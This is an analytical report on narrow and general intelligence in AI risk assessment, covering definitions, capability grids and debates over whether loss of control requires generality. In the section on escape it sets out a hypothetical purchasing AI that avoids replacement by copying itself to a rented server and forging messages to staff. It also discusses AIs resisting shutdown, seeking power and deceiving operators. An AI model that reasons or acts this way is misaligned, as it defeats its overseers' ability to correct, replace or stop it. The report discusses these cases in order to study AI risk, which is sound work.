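# Narrow and general intelligence in the assessment of AI risk

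## What narrow and general intelligence mean

Narrow intelligence is competence confined to one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is a program that plays the board game Go. The best of these beat every professional player but cannot play draughts or summarise a letter. General intelligence is the capacity to do well, or learn to do well, across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. It comes in degrees. People have a good deal of it, and the language models behind chatbots have some. Researchers disagree about how to measure it, and a few doubt that the term names any single thing.

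The difference matters when judging how dangerous an AI system is, because skill at a task is a poor guide to danger. A Go engine already plays far better than the best humans, and making it stronger would endanger nobody. An equally narrow system that designs toxic molecules could be dangerous. A system with middling skill at thousands of tasks, an internet connection and access to a company's bank account poses problems that a Go engine doesn't.

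### Competence, generality and autonomy

Competence, generality and autonomy can vary separately in an AI system, though discussions of powerful AI often conflate them. Competence is how well a system does a given task. A system is superhuman at a task if it does better than the best people under stated conditions. The conditions matter, since amateurs have beaten superhuman Go engines by steering them into odd positions. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can handle. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human direction.

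*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy and on generality. It also grades "efficacy", which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. In its ratings of four well-known systems, a system that rates higher on one property does not always rate higher on the others.

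| System | Autonomy | Generality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go program) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The self-driving car has the most autonomy and the most power to hurt someone, but it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 can translate, give advice and program, but it has the least autonomy of the four because it responds only when a person types, and another person has to act on the answer. Two researchers assigned these grades by judgement, not measurement, but it would be hard to justify grades in which autonomy and generality rose together.

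In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) also treat autonomy as a separate dimension, one of five on which they compare agents. Generality is not one of the five. A general agent, meaning a system that can pursue aims by acting in many kinds of situation, needs a fair amount of both autonomy and generality.

### Two definitions of intelligence

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) examined six leading definitions of intelligence and noted that none is widely accepted. Two of them bear directly on the distinction between narrow and general intelligence. One measures intelligence by what a system achieves, and the other by how efficiently it learns.

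Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into mathematics. In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's intelligence is

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**, summed over every environment μ in the set E.

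The symbols have the following meanings.

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be anything that takes in observations and produces actions.
- μ (mu) is one environment: a rule that fixes how probable each observation and reward is, given what has happened so far. A game of chess is an environment, and the goal is implicit in the rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
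- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it (its Kolmogorov complexity).
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment carries in the sum. Each extra bit of description halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.
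- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The environments are weighted because E is infinite, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose weights that make "simpler environments count more", as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) puts it. This choice follows Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58 next.

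Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on this measure. Its expected reward at chess is high, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, then picks the action that looks best nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. The crude learner scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it.

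This order is right for a measure of general intelligence, but it does not rank the programs by danger, since neither threatens anybody. It also shows that generality does not imply a high level of ability. The formula has two further drawbacks. Nobody can compute K exactly, so any real test can only approximate it, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge. The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. A risk assessor has a particular reason to doubt the weighting, because a national power grid takes a very long program to describe, so performance there would count for almost nothing.

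Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to a different habit, inferring intelligence from skill. When a person plays chess well, we can infer general ability because the player had to learn the game. The inference fails for machines because developers can give them skill by building in their own knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of training data. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one on file and returns the stored action. With enough stored examples, the table could master any video game without understanding anything beyond those examples. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, needed 45,000 years' worth of play, and even then it handled only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

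Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. The definition takes account of what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the test tasks differ from the practice (their generalisation difficulty). If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks they could not have prepared for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The formal version separates the "intelligent system", which does the learning, from the "skill program" it produces, which has a fixed competence at one task. Deep Blue was a skill program in this sense, and the intelligence behind it belonged to the engineers at IBM.

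Chollet built ARC to test for this kind of intelligence, using abstract visual puzzles that people find easy and that memorised knowledge does little to solve. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a benchmark tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure little beyond aptitude at those puzzles. It finds the opposite fault in definitions based on performance, which can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

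Both ideas are useful in assessing risk. Performance scores describe what a system can do at release. How efficiently it learns new skills affects how soon those scores will be out of date, and whether someone could teach it a dangerous skill with a modest amount of data.

### Grades of generality

Neither definition is easy to apply to a commercial product. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a coarser scheme that sorts systems into a grid. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system about as capable as a person at most tasks. The grid's rows give performance relative to people who have the skill in question, and its columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The examples below reflect the state of the field in September 2023.

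| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | At or slightly above an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2 Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

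The right-hand column has become outdated fastest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes current models as already superhuman in many respects, but not yet general enough to count as AGI. The bottom right-hand cell is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *From AGI to ASI* uses a stricter definition, under which the system must outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything.

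A system must reach a given level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level in the general column. Morris and colleagues decline to specify what percentage counts as "most." They allow for large differences between skills at the same level, and suggest that the order in which a system acquires its skills may matter for safety, for example if it becomes strong at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

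They also connect the grid to risk. They expect the risks from all narrow systems, and from general ones below Expert, to come mainly from how people use them. They associate existential catastrophe mostly with the top two general levels, where a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. They argue for this prediction briefly, and much of the debate over narrow and general AI is about whether it is right.

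Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from "AI as a tool" to "AI as an agent". Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy feasible, but designers and users choose the level, and they may give a very capable system little autonomy.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that two columns are too few to support a forecast of a system's impact. They put five degrees in their place, above a zero for systems that can do nothing:

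1. The system masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related ones.
2. It masters a family of related tasks with a common structure, such as board games.
3. It works across domains that call for different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
4. It works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
5. It can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

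They expect highly specialised systems to cause trouble within their own field and seldom beyond it, whereas a general system may spread a fault from one sector to another or behave unexpectedly in a setting nobody planned for. That seems right for AlphaGo. It is less convincing for a narrow program that controls something everybody depends on, such as load balancing on an electricity network, because the degrees measure only how many domains a system covers and not which ones.

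### Three systems and ten tasks

The result of an assessment can depend heavily on how the assessor combines the scores, as an invented example shows. Suppose an assessor tests three systems on ten tasks, scoring each task by the percentage of attempts that succeed, and the best human experts score 90 on every task. System A, much like a Go engine, scores 100 on one task and 0 on the other nine. System B scores 40 on all ten. System C scores 100 on five tasks and 0 on the other five.

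| System | Mean | Minimum | Superhuman skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 5 |

C has the highest mean, followed by B and then A. B has the highest minimum, while A and C both have a minimum of zero. C has the most superhuman skills, followed by A and then B.

Each of these summaries has some support in the literature. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, use the mean, defining generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, come closer to the minimum. They propose comparing systems with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and they treat a score below the human median on any one as a significant weakness. The general column of Morris and colleagues works roughly by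 counting the tasks on which a system passes some threshold.

A simple mean gives every task equal weight, which is itself a choice. B averages 40 under any weighting, so A scores higher once its one task carries more than 40 per cent of the total weight. An assessor who weighted tasks by the harm they make possible could easily give A's task that much weight if the task were designing a pathogen.

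A system's lowest success rate matters when a plan needs every skill. If a plan requires ten successes in a row, one at each task, and the attempts are independent, B completes it about once in ten thousand tries, while A and C never do. If B can repeat each step until it works, it finishes after an average of 25 attempts in total. Extra attempts don't help C, but a human partner with the five skills it lacks would make it the most useful of the three.

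None of the three numbers is enough, so an assessor does better to keep the capability profile, which lists the score for each skill. Dhar and colleagues reach a similar view because, of two systems with the same mean, one might fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They would add a second figure for how tightly a system's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty, and they count tighter clustering as more general. That figure needs careful interpretation, because their formula rates a system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder as more general than one that does the same up to difficulty 10.

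Even a profile can mislead if each entry is an average. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn a language model's success into failure, in ways users find hard to predict. A model can therefore be very good at a task on average but unreliable on a particular case.

### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

A system's training distribution is the range of situations it learned from, along with how often each occurred. Suppose a program learned to sort photographs into cats and dogs from many thousands of labelled colour pictures of household pets. A new snapshot of a pet tabby comes from the same distribution, so the program will probably classify it correctly. Chollet calls this ability to handle new examples of a known kind local generalisation.

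A pencil sketch of a cat, or a thermal image of one at night, is out of distribution for the program, meaning that it differs from the training distribution in ways that affect performance. Not every difference counts, because every new photograph differs from the old ones somehow, and a cat on an unfamiliar sofa may cause no difficulty. A photograph of a fox is a worse problem because the program can only answer "cat" or "dog", and it may do so with high confidence.

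How often each kind of example appears in the training data matters, as well as which kinds appear. If one training picture in a thousand showed a hairless cat, the program could get all of those pictures wrong and its overall accuracy would hardly suffer. But it would then be wrong about most of the pictures a breeder of hairless cats gave it.

Chollet places two further degrees above local generalisation. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations the designers did not foresee. A car that could drive anywhere would have it, as would a robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no example outside living things. This scale from narrow to general grades systems by how far they can go beyond their training. On this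 view, a long list of tasks that a system can do is weaker evidence of generality, because the system might have trained on all of them.

### The harms at issue

This report considers three kinds of harm from AI, leaving aside slower effects such as job losses. Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with an AI system, such as using one to make a poison more effective. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as a crash caused by a driving program that learned on dry roads and misjudges a snowy bend. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions they oppose. Researchers disagree more about whether loss of control requires general intelligence than they do about the other two harms.

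## The case that loss of control requires general intelligence

The argument that only a general intelligence could escape human control begins with a comparison between humans and chimpanzees, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI. The two species share about 95 per cent of their DNA, and human brains are only about three times as large. Yet people, unlike chimpanzees, learn physics, sailing, contract law and thousands of other things for which they evolved no instinct. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Yudkowsky infers that human brains have some set of features, missing from chimpanzee brains, that together let people learn a huge variety of subjects. He calls this ability general intelligence and leaves open how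 it works.

Human intelligence is not fully general. People learn to walk far more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively the simpler problem. Even so, their intelligence is general enough to have given them power over every other large animal. A chimpanzee is stronger than a person of the same weight, but it cannot resist a logging company because it does not know what a company is. An AI that learned new subjects much better than people do might leave people in a similar position.

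The comparison with humans is weaker evidence than it seems. Humans had roughly their present brains for hundreds of thousands of years but spent most of that time as foragers, which suggests that much of their power must come from language and from knowledge that builds up over generations. The role of accumulated knowledge offers little reassurance about AI, since a system that learns from a large share of the world's writing starts with that knowledge.

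Yudkowsky also separates "general" from "human-level". People confuse the two because humans are the only species known to have much general intelligence. But human minds evolved piece by piece and include specialized abilities for running, throwing stones and outwitting other people. A mind built differently might lack those abilities, be weaker than a person overall, and still learn a very wide range of things. An assessor who waits for an AI to match people at everything could therefore miss the point at which it becomes general enough to cause trouble.

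Some hard problems can be solved without general intelligence. Some people predicted that superhuman Go would require it, and they were wrong. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), a record of their discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, but he was not fine with an AI designing nanomachinery that factories made of protein could build. He thought only the nanomachinery offered a way to change who holds power in the world. However, designing molecules could itself be a narrow skill. A system with only that skill would still need someone to build its designs, and the harm would then be misuse or an accident.

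### Learning each task, or learning to generalise

Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* contrasts two ways in which an AI might come to have the breadth that Yudkowsky describes. Under the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately, much as engineers had to devise a separate appliance for each use of electricity. Under the generalisation-based approach, a system can understand a new task with little or no training on it, because it reuses skills it learned elsewhere. Ngo's early example was GPT-2, a language model that did well at many language tasks after OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in a text. People are another example, since they can learn accountancy even though neither evolution nor childhood gave them much practice at it.

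Ngo expects the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever data is plentiful. He thinks it will produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and that it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He doubts that it could produce a good chief executive, who has to set a company's direction, decide whom to hire and write speeches. Doing any of this well depends on the industry, the company's size and culture, its rivals, its relations with governments, and how all of these will change over decades. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, often needs billions of steps for much simpler tasks. Nobody can simulate a company and the world around it well enough to supply that much practice, and there are far too few real chief executives to learn from.

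So an AI that could run a company would have learned most of what it needed from other tasks. Ngo thinks a huge effort, with help from specialised AI systems, might succeed in training an AI directly for the job, but he expects developers to build general systems well before that. Eric Drexler, by contrast, expects specialised services to do even this kind of work.

Escaping human control is more like running a company than playing Go, because it depends on particular people, contracts and computers, and a failed attempt may prevent further practice. If Ngo is right about chief executives, an AI able to escape would probably have acquired the ability by generalising, without being trained to escape. A developer could accidentally provide some of the practice, for instance by training an agent on office work and computer security exercises.

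The two approaches are the ends of a scale. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned only by playing against itself, then beat opponents with quite different styles. This could be seen as a single task or a small feat of generalisation. Ngo made a similar point about language models in the discussion with Yudkowsky, saying that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them at a higher level of abstraction. This makes it hard to say where on the scale a loss of control becomes possible.

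### What an escape would take

Suppose a supermarket chain gives an AI the job of buying its stock as cheaply as possible, along with an email account and authority to sign orders. The managers dislike how the AI treats small suppliers and plan to replace it on Friday. To prevent this, the AI would need three things.

1. It would need a model of its own situation. It would have to work out that the "purchasing system" in a manager's email is the program now reading the email, that it will buy nothing after Friday, and that certain people and machines will carry out the replacement.
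2. It would need plans that use means outside its assigned task. No way of buying vegetables will stop the replacement. Copying its own files to a rented server might, and so might a forged message telling the technical staff that the managers have changed their minds.
3. It would need to adapt when people respond. An engineer notices the bill for the server and closes the account, or somebody telephones the manager to check the message. An AI with only one plan fails at this point.

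An AI escaping human control would draw on knowledge of computing, office routine and what makes people suspicious. The reason for thinking that this takes general intelligence is that the AI would have to use this knowledge without having trained for the particular situation or being able to rehearse.

An AI could have all three abilities and still let the managers replace it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in distinguishing the claim that power would help with most goals from the claim that a superintelligent agent would seek power. An agent might never seek power even if it would be useful, perhaps because an attempt would probably fail.

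AlphaZero has none of the three abilities. Its only input is the state of the board, which is the same whether or not an engineer is about to unplug the machine. Its only actions are moves. In Go it can place a stone on one of 361 points or pass, and no sequence of moves can bribe someone or copy a file. It adapts to its opponent's moves, but it could not respond if the opponent changed the rules or left the room. More computing power would let it examine more moves but would give it no information about engineers. A language model differs first in its output, which is text and can be a poem, a purchase order or a command to a computer.

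Two cases complicate the list. *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (Krakovna, 2015) describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, on a configurable circuit board. The program instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers. It used something outside its assigned task even though it had no model of those computers. This was possible because the researchers tested its designs on real hardware, where blind trial and error can stumble on things that a simulated Go board doesn't contain.

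Krakovna also points out that today's computer viruses are hard to shut down once they have copied themselves onto thousands of machines. A virus has no model of its situation. People usually defeat it because, unlike the virus, they can learn. Once they close the security hole it relies on, that version can spread no further. But bacteria become resistant to antibiotics through variation and selection, without learning or understanding anything, and self-copying programs that varied at random could in principle adapt in a similar way. So the claim that loss of control requires general intelligence is too strong if it covers every program that people cannot get rid of. It is much more plausible for a single system that outmanoeuvres the people trying to stop it.

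### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, argues that general intelligence is necessary for the worst danger but not sufficient. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) traces this danger to the combination of high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). When he wrote, he thought only humans combined all three. He would ban AI systems that match or exceed top human ability on all of them. He thinks other AI systems pose "risks we can govern", as people govern other powerful technologies.

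Aguirre's main reason is that general systems are harder to predict. A strong chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it never does anything except play chess. People cannot foresee even what kinds of things a general system will do. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text and found that it had abilities they had neither intended nor predicted. A system is easier to limit when people know what it might do. This argument risks being circular, because Aguirre at one point defines narrow AI by its predictability. If "narrow" means "predictable", then narrow systems stay within bounds by definition, and an assessor still has to find out whether a given product is narrow in that sense.

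Aguirre considers systems with only one of the three properties the least problematic, and says that a second brings higher risk and calls for "major efforts to manage". He is guarded about whether people can manage systems with two. His answer is "a clear...maybe", and only while the tools remain about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Models have become much more capable since then. The three possible pairs of properties also differ a good deal.

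Systems that are general and intelligent but not autonomous look the least secure. Anyone with access to a capable chatbot can turn it into an agent by writing a short program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with a stunted ability to plan, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Even an oracle could end up in charge. He imagines a chief executive whose AI gives excellent advice so reliably that the human's job becomes clicking "yes, go ahead". By then the company can no longer do without the system, even though it has not escaped.

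Autonomous, intelligent systems are easier to control if they are narrow. A self-driving lorry can kill someone before anyone intervenes, but its owners know what it does and how to stop it, and it will not deceive them to keep operating. A system that people can stop may still be dangerous. Aguirre would regulate an AI with expert knowledge of viruses more strictly even if it were narrow and took no actions of its own.

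That leaves autonomous, general systems of modest ability, which fail at long plans because errors multiply. Aguirre notes that an agent needs about 97 per cent reliability at each of 20 steps to complete a task half the time. At 90 per cent, it would succeed only 12 per cent of the time. But developers can run many copies of a program. If ten such agents tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 73 per cent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since the first failure would put people on their guard. Aguirre grants that autonomous AI at roughly human level might be manageable, as clever and wilful people more or less are. He worries that it would not stay at that level, because competition between companies and the systems' own work on AI research would push it higher.

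So two of the pairs are governable mainly as long as the third property isn't added. Adding autonomy to a general and intelligent system takes little effort, and developers are working hard to make general agents more intelligent. The claim is strongest for narrow systems, at least when the harm is loss of control.

### Two meanings of intelligence

A different kind of objection is that escape does take general intelligence, but that this does not make a general AI dangerous. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) set out what they take to be the standard argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. It has two premises. The first, the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that people could not control it. The second, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence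 can go with more or less any final goal.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, meaning the kind humans have but at a higher level, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. An argument is invalid if its key word changes meaning between premises, so they try using the same meaning in both.

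Suppose first that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. A chess program finds excellent means to its goal, but it knows nothing beyond the board, so it is hard to see how it could threaten anyone. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had imagined a chess computer that realises it would win more games if it had more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and if nobody could turn it off. Müller and Cannon reply that such a computer has stepped outside the frame of chess, and that moving between frames is a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

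If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, the orthogonality thesis is in doubt. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, including for moral reasons, and a being far more intelligent than people should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. People who warn about AI suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or conclude that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet they seem to assume that it could never think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon consider the distinction between these two sets of thoughts arbitrary.

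If they are right, the ability an AI needs to escape would also let it see that it ought not to. The argument traced from Yudkowsky to Aguirre would then still show what an AI needs to be dangerous, but there would no longer be a reason to expect an AI with that ability to be dangerous.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021). He argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, because he cannot think of any part of intelligence that does not serve some goal. He then goes through four ways a superintelligent AI might keep a terrible goal, using the example of an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible.

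- It might be unable to reflect on its goals. Häggström rules this out, since a superintelligence can by definition do whatever thinking people can.
- It might be able to reflect but not do so. It would certainly think about its intermediate goals, such as getting more steel. He leaves open how often it would question its final goal, and suspects that this depends on its design.
- It might reflect and decide against any change, which he considers the normal case.
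- It might change its goal and then not act on the new one. He rules this out too, because an AI's goal just is whatever it acts to achieve.

The argument depends mostly on the third possibility. To decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips, the AI needs a standard of comparison. Its goal is still to make paperclips, so it judges each choice by how many paperclips would result. Keeping the goal nearly always leads to more. Häggström describes an exception in which a still more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker. If the captive adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. The captive agrees to rewrite its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

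In discussing AlphaGo+++, Häggström says that calling a thought "accessible" is ambiguous. It could mean that the AI can consider whether a statement is true, or that it can come to believe the statement. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, but it will not come to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Greater intelligence makes that belief less accessible, because the statement is false. The statement that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, may be inaccessible in the same sense. If utility means the number of Go games won, killing everyone without changing that number has a utility of exactly zero, so the AI would understand the statement and reject it. Häggström adds that human flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion about what we want rather than a sign of superior intelligence.

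Häggström admits that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, could undermine his argument, but only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could also discover those truths and would be compelled to act on them once it knew them. He calls this package of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. If the whole package holds, his argument about the paperclip maker fails. He also concedes that his defence of fixed goals partly assumes what it sets out to show. People might be in danger even if the package holds, because if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might have reason to replace human beings with something that experiences pleasure more efficiently. Häggström doubts the package but cannot rule it out, so he concludes that it lowers the risk without removing it. He puts the chance of an existential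 catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10 per cent.

### Whether the argument survives

Häggström has the stronger argument on the charge of equivocation. Generality concerns how many kinds of situation a system can handle, while calling intelligence instrumental means that it takes its ends as given, so a system's intelligence could be both general and instrumental. Müller and Cannon cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an account of instrumental intelligence, and that definition requires success in a wide range of environments. The line between AlphaGo+++'s thoughts is not arbitrary either. An agent whose goal is to win at Go has a reason to think about its electricity supply, since a power cut would lose it the game. That goal gives it no reason to care about promises, except where breaking one might lose it a game.

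Müller and Cannon consider one repair of this kind, that an AI might recognise what is right but have no motive to do it. They answer that this assumption would need its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. That may be so, but it hardly matters to someone assessing risk which premise the argument relies on, because an AI that knows it is doing wrong and carries on is as dangerous as one that never considers whether its actions are wrong.

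The weaker part of Häggström's reply is its assumption that an AI has one settled final goal and judges every proposed change against it. Training leaves a language model with a mixture of tendencies that may conflict, and nobody writes in a final goal to settle the conflicts. Reflection might well change how the model resolves them, and Häggström's mechanism doesn't determine whether it would. Such changes would not necessarily be improvements. Intelligent people who reflect on their aims all their lives still reach very different ones, becoming nationalists, monks or number theorists, even though they have far more in common with one another than with a machine. Even an AI whose aims would eventually improve through reflection could do a great deal of damage first.

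The argument therefore holds in a more modest form. It requires only a real possibility that an AI general enough to escape would have aims that people could not live with, and Müller and Cannon give no strong reason to exclude that. Loss of control need not be certain, and not every goal has to be equally compatible with high intelligence. The argument also doesn't require the runaway self-improvement on which they base the singularity claim. Krakovna expected general AI to be an existential risk even if an intelligence explosion were impossible, partly because institutions respond slowly and a system with internet access could copy itself.

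Müller and Cannon's point about chess programs is sound, and it supports the view they set out to criticise. A system that cannot leave the frame of its task will not take control of anything, however well it performs the task. They add that highly capable AI without general intelligence could still cause significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly.

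## The case that specialised systems need not become general agents

If only a general agent could escape human control, people could avoid that danger by never building one. But if only general agents could provide the benefits of very capable AI, people would have to give up those benefits too. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that specialised systems could also provide them. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a world in which AI can do every human task better than people can, although no single system does more than a small part of the work. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

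### Superhuman ability as a collection of services

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client within limits on time and resources. The main example is translation. A superhuman translator would need to know a lot about history, chemistry and human motives, because nobody can translate a chemistry textbook well without knowing some chemistry. But the program would still only take in one string of characters and put out another. Nothing in that job gives it a reason to acquire money or to stop anyone from switching it off.

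The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Book Review* (2019) that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, whereas engineers could build a car, a crane and a gun, each better than the body at its particular task. Drexler expects engineers to divide mental work among specialised systems in the same way.

A fixed list of services would not amount to general intelligence, because somebody would always want something that was not on it, so Drexler includes the service of building new services. When a client needs something that no existing system can do, development services work out what the client wants, then design, train and test a new system. The whole collection can therefore take on any task, although no single system in it can. Drexler's 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, treats the "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services"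 as the counterpart of the "general" in AGI.

The world Drexler describes includes agents. He counts a self-driving car as one because it makes plans and acts on them, but it is a product with a limited job. He considers it unnecessary to build a single agent that pursues open-ended goals and also contains the machinery for its own improvement.

Learning and competence can be separated, but Drexler thinks people tend to assume they go together because they are so closely connected in humans. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, the expert could still solve those problems. Software developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a version that stays the same until the next update. Makers of self-driving cars collect experience from the whole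 fleet, train on it centrally and send out new software. A thousand cars gather as much experience in a day as one car would in nearly three years, so a car that learned only from its own journeys could not compete. No car has to modify itself, and engineers can test each version before customers use it.

### How AI research could speed itself up

Drexler thinks AI progress could accelerate just as much without a self-improving AI as with one. In the best-known account of runaway progress, such an AI rewrites its own code, becomes better at rewriting it, and soon far surpasses its makers. Drexler reasons that advances in AI will let developers automate more and more human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do, and will therefore speed up AI research.

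AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as devising training methods, writing benchmarks, and designing networks and chips. One service might propose a change to a training method, a second might run the experiments, and a third might compare the results. If the change works, engineers adopt it and use it to train better versions of all three services. The improvement becomes part of a shared stock of methods, and no individual system has improved itself. Drexler could point to early cases, since by 2018 programs had outperformed people at designing parts of neural networks. A senior person at DeepMind had told him that choosing the settings that govern how a network trains would always need human judgement, but DeepMind then published a method that did it better than people.

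Drexler does not think human oversight would slow this down much. He argues that basic research could run fast with little supervision, because the algorithms it produces do nothing in the world until someone applies them. Applications need more guidance, but developers have to find out what customers want anyway. He seems too relaxed about basic research, because a flaw in a popular training method would spread to every application that used it.

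One argument against building a general agent is that an AI would have to be good at building AI before it could improve itself enough to seize power. Its developers could use that skill as soon as it appeared, in separate components that they could inspect, and would have no reason to build it into one opaque agent. A single agent would be no simpler, since it would need all the same functions. Drexler adds that optimising a system for a limited task tends to remove whatever does not serve the task, so such components would have no spare capacity for planning to take over the world.

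### Risks that remain

Drexler still sees dangers in a world of AI services, and worries most about the people who would use them. In the 2018 talk he said that an AI planning to take over the world would have to overthrow the government of China, presumably at the first attempt, without knowing what surveillance or AI the Chinese had. He thought an intelligent system would see that this was a bad plan. He thought disaster was much more likely to come from a government or criminal group with superhuman help in hacking, propaganda and military planning.

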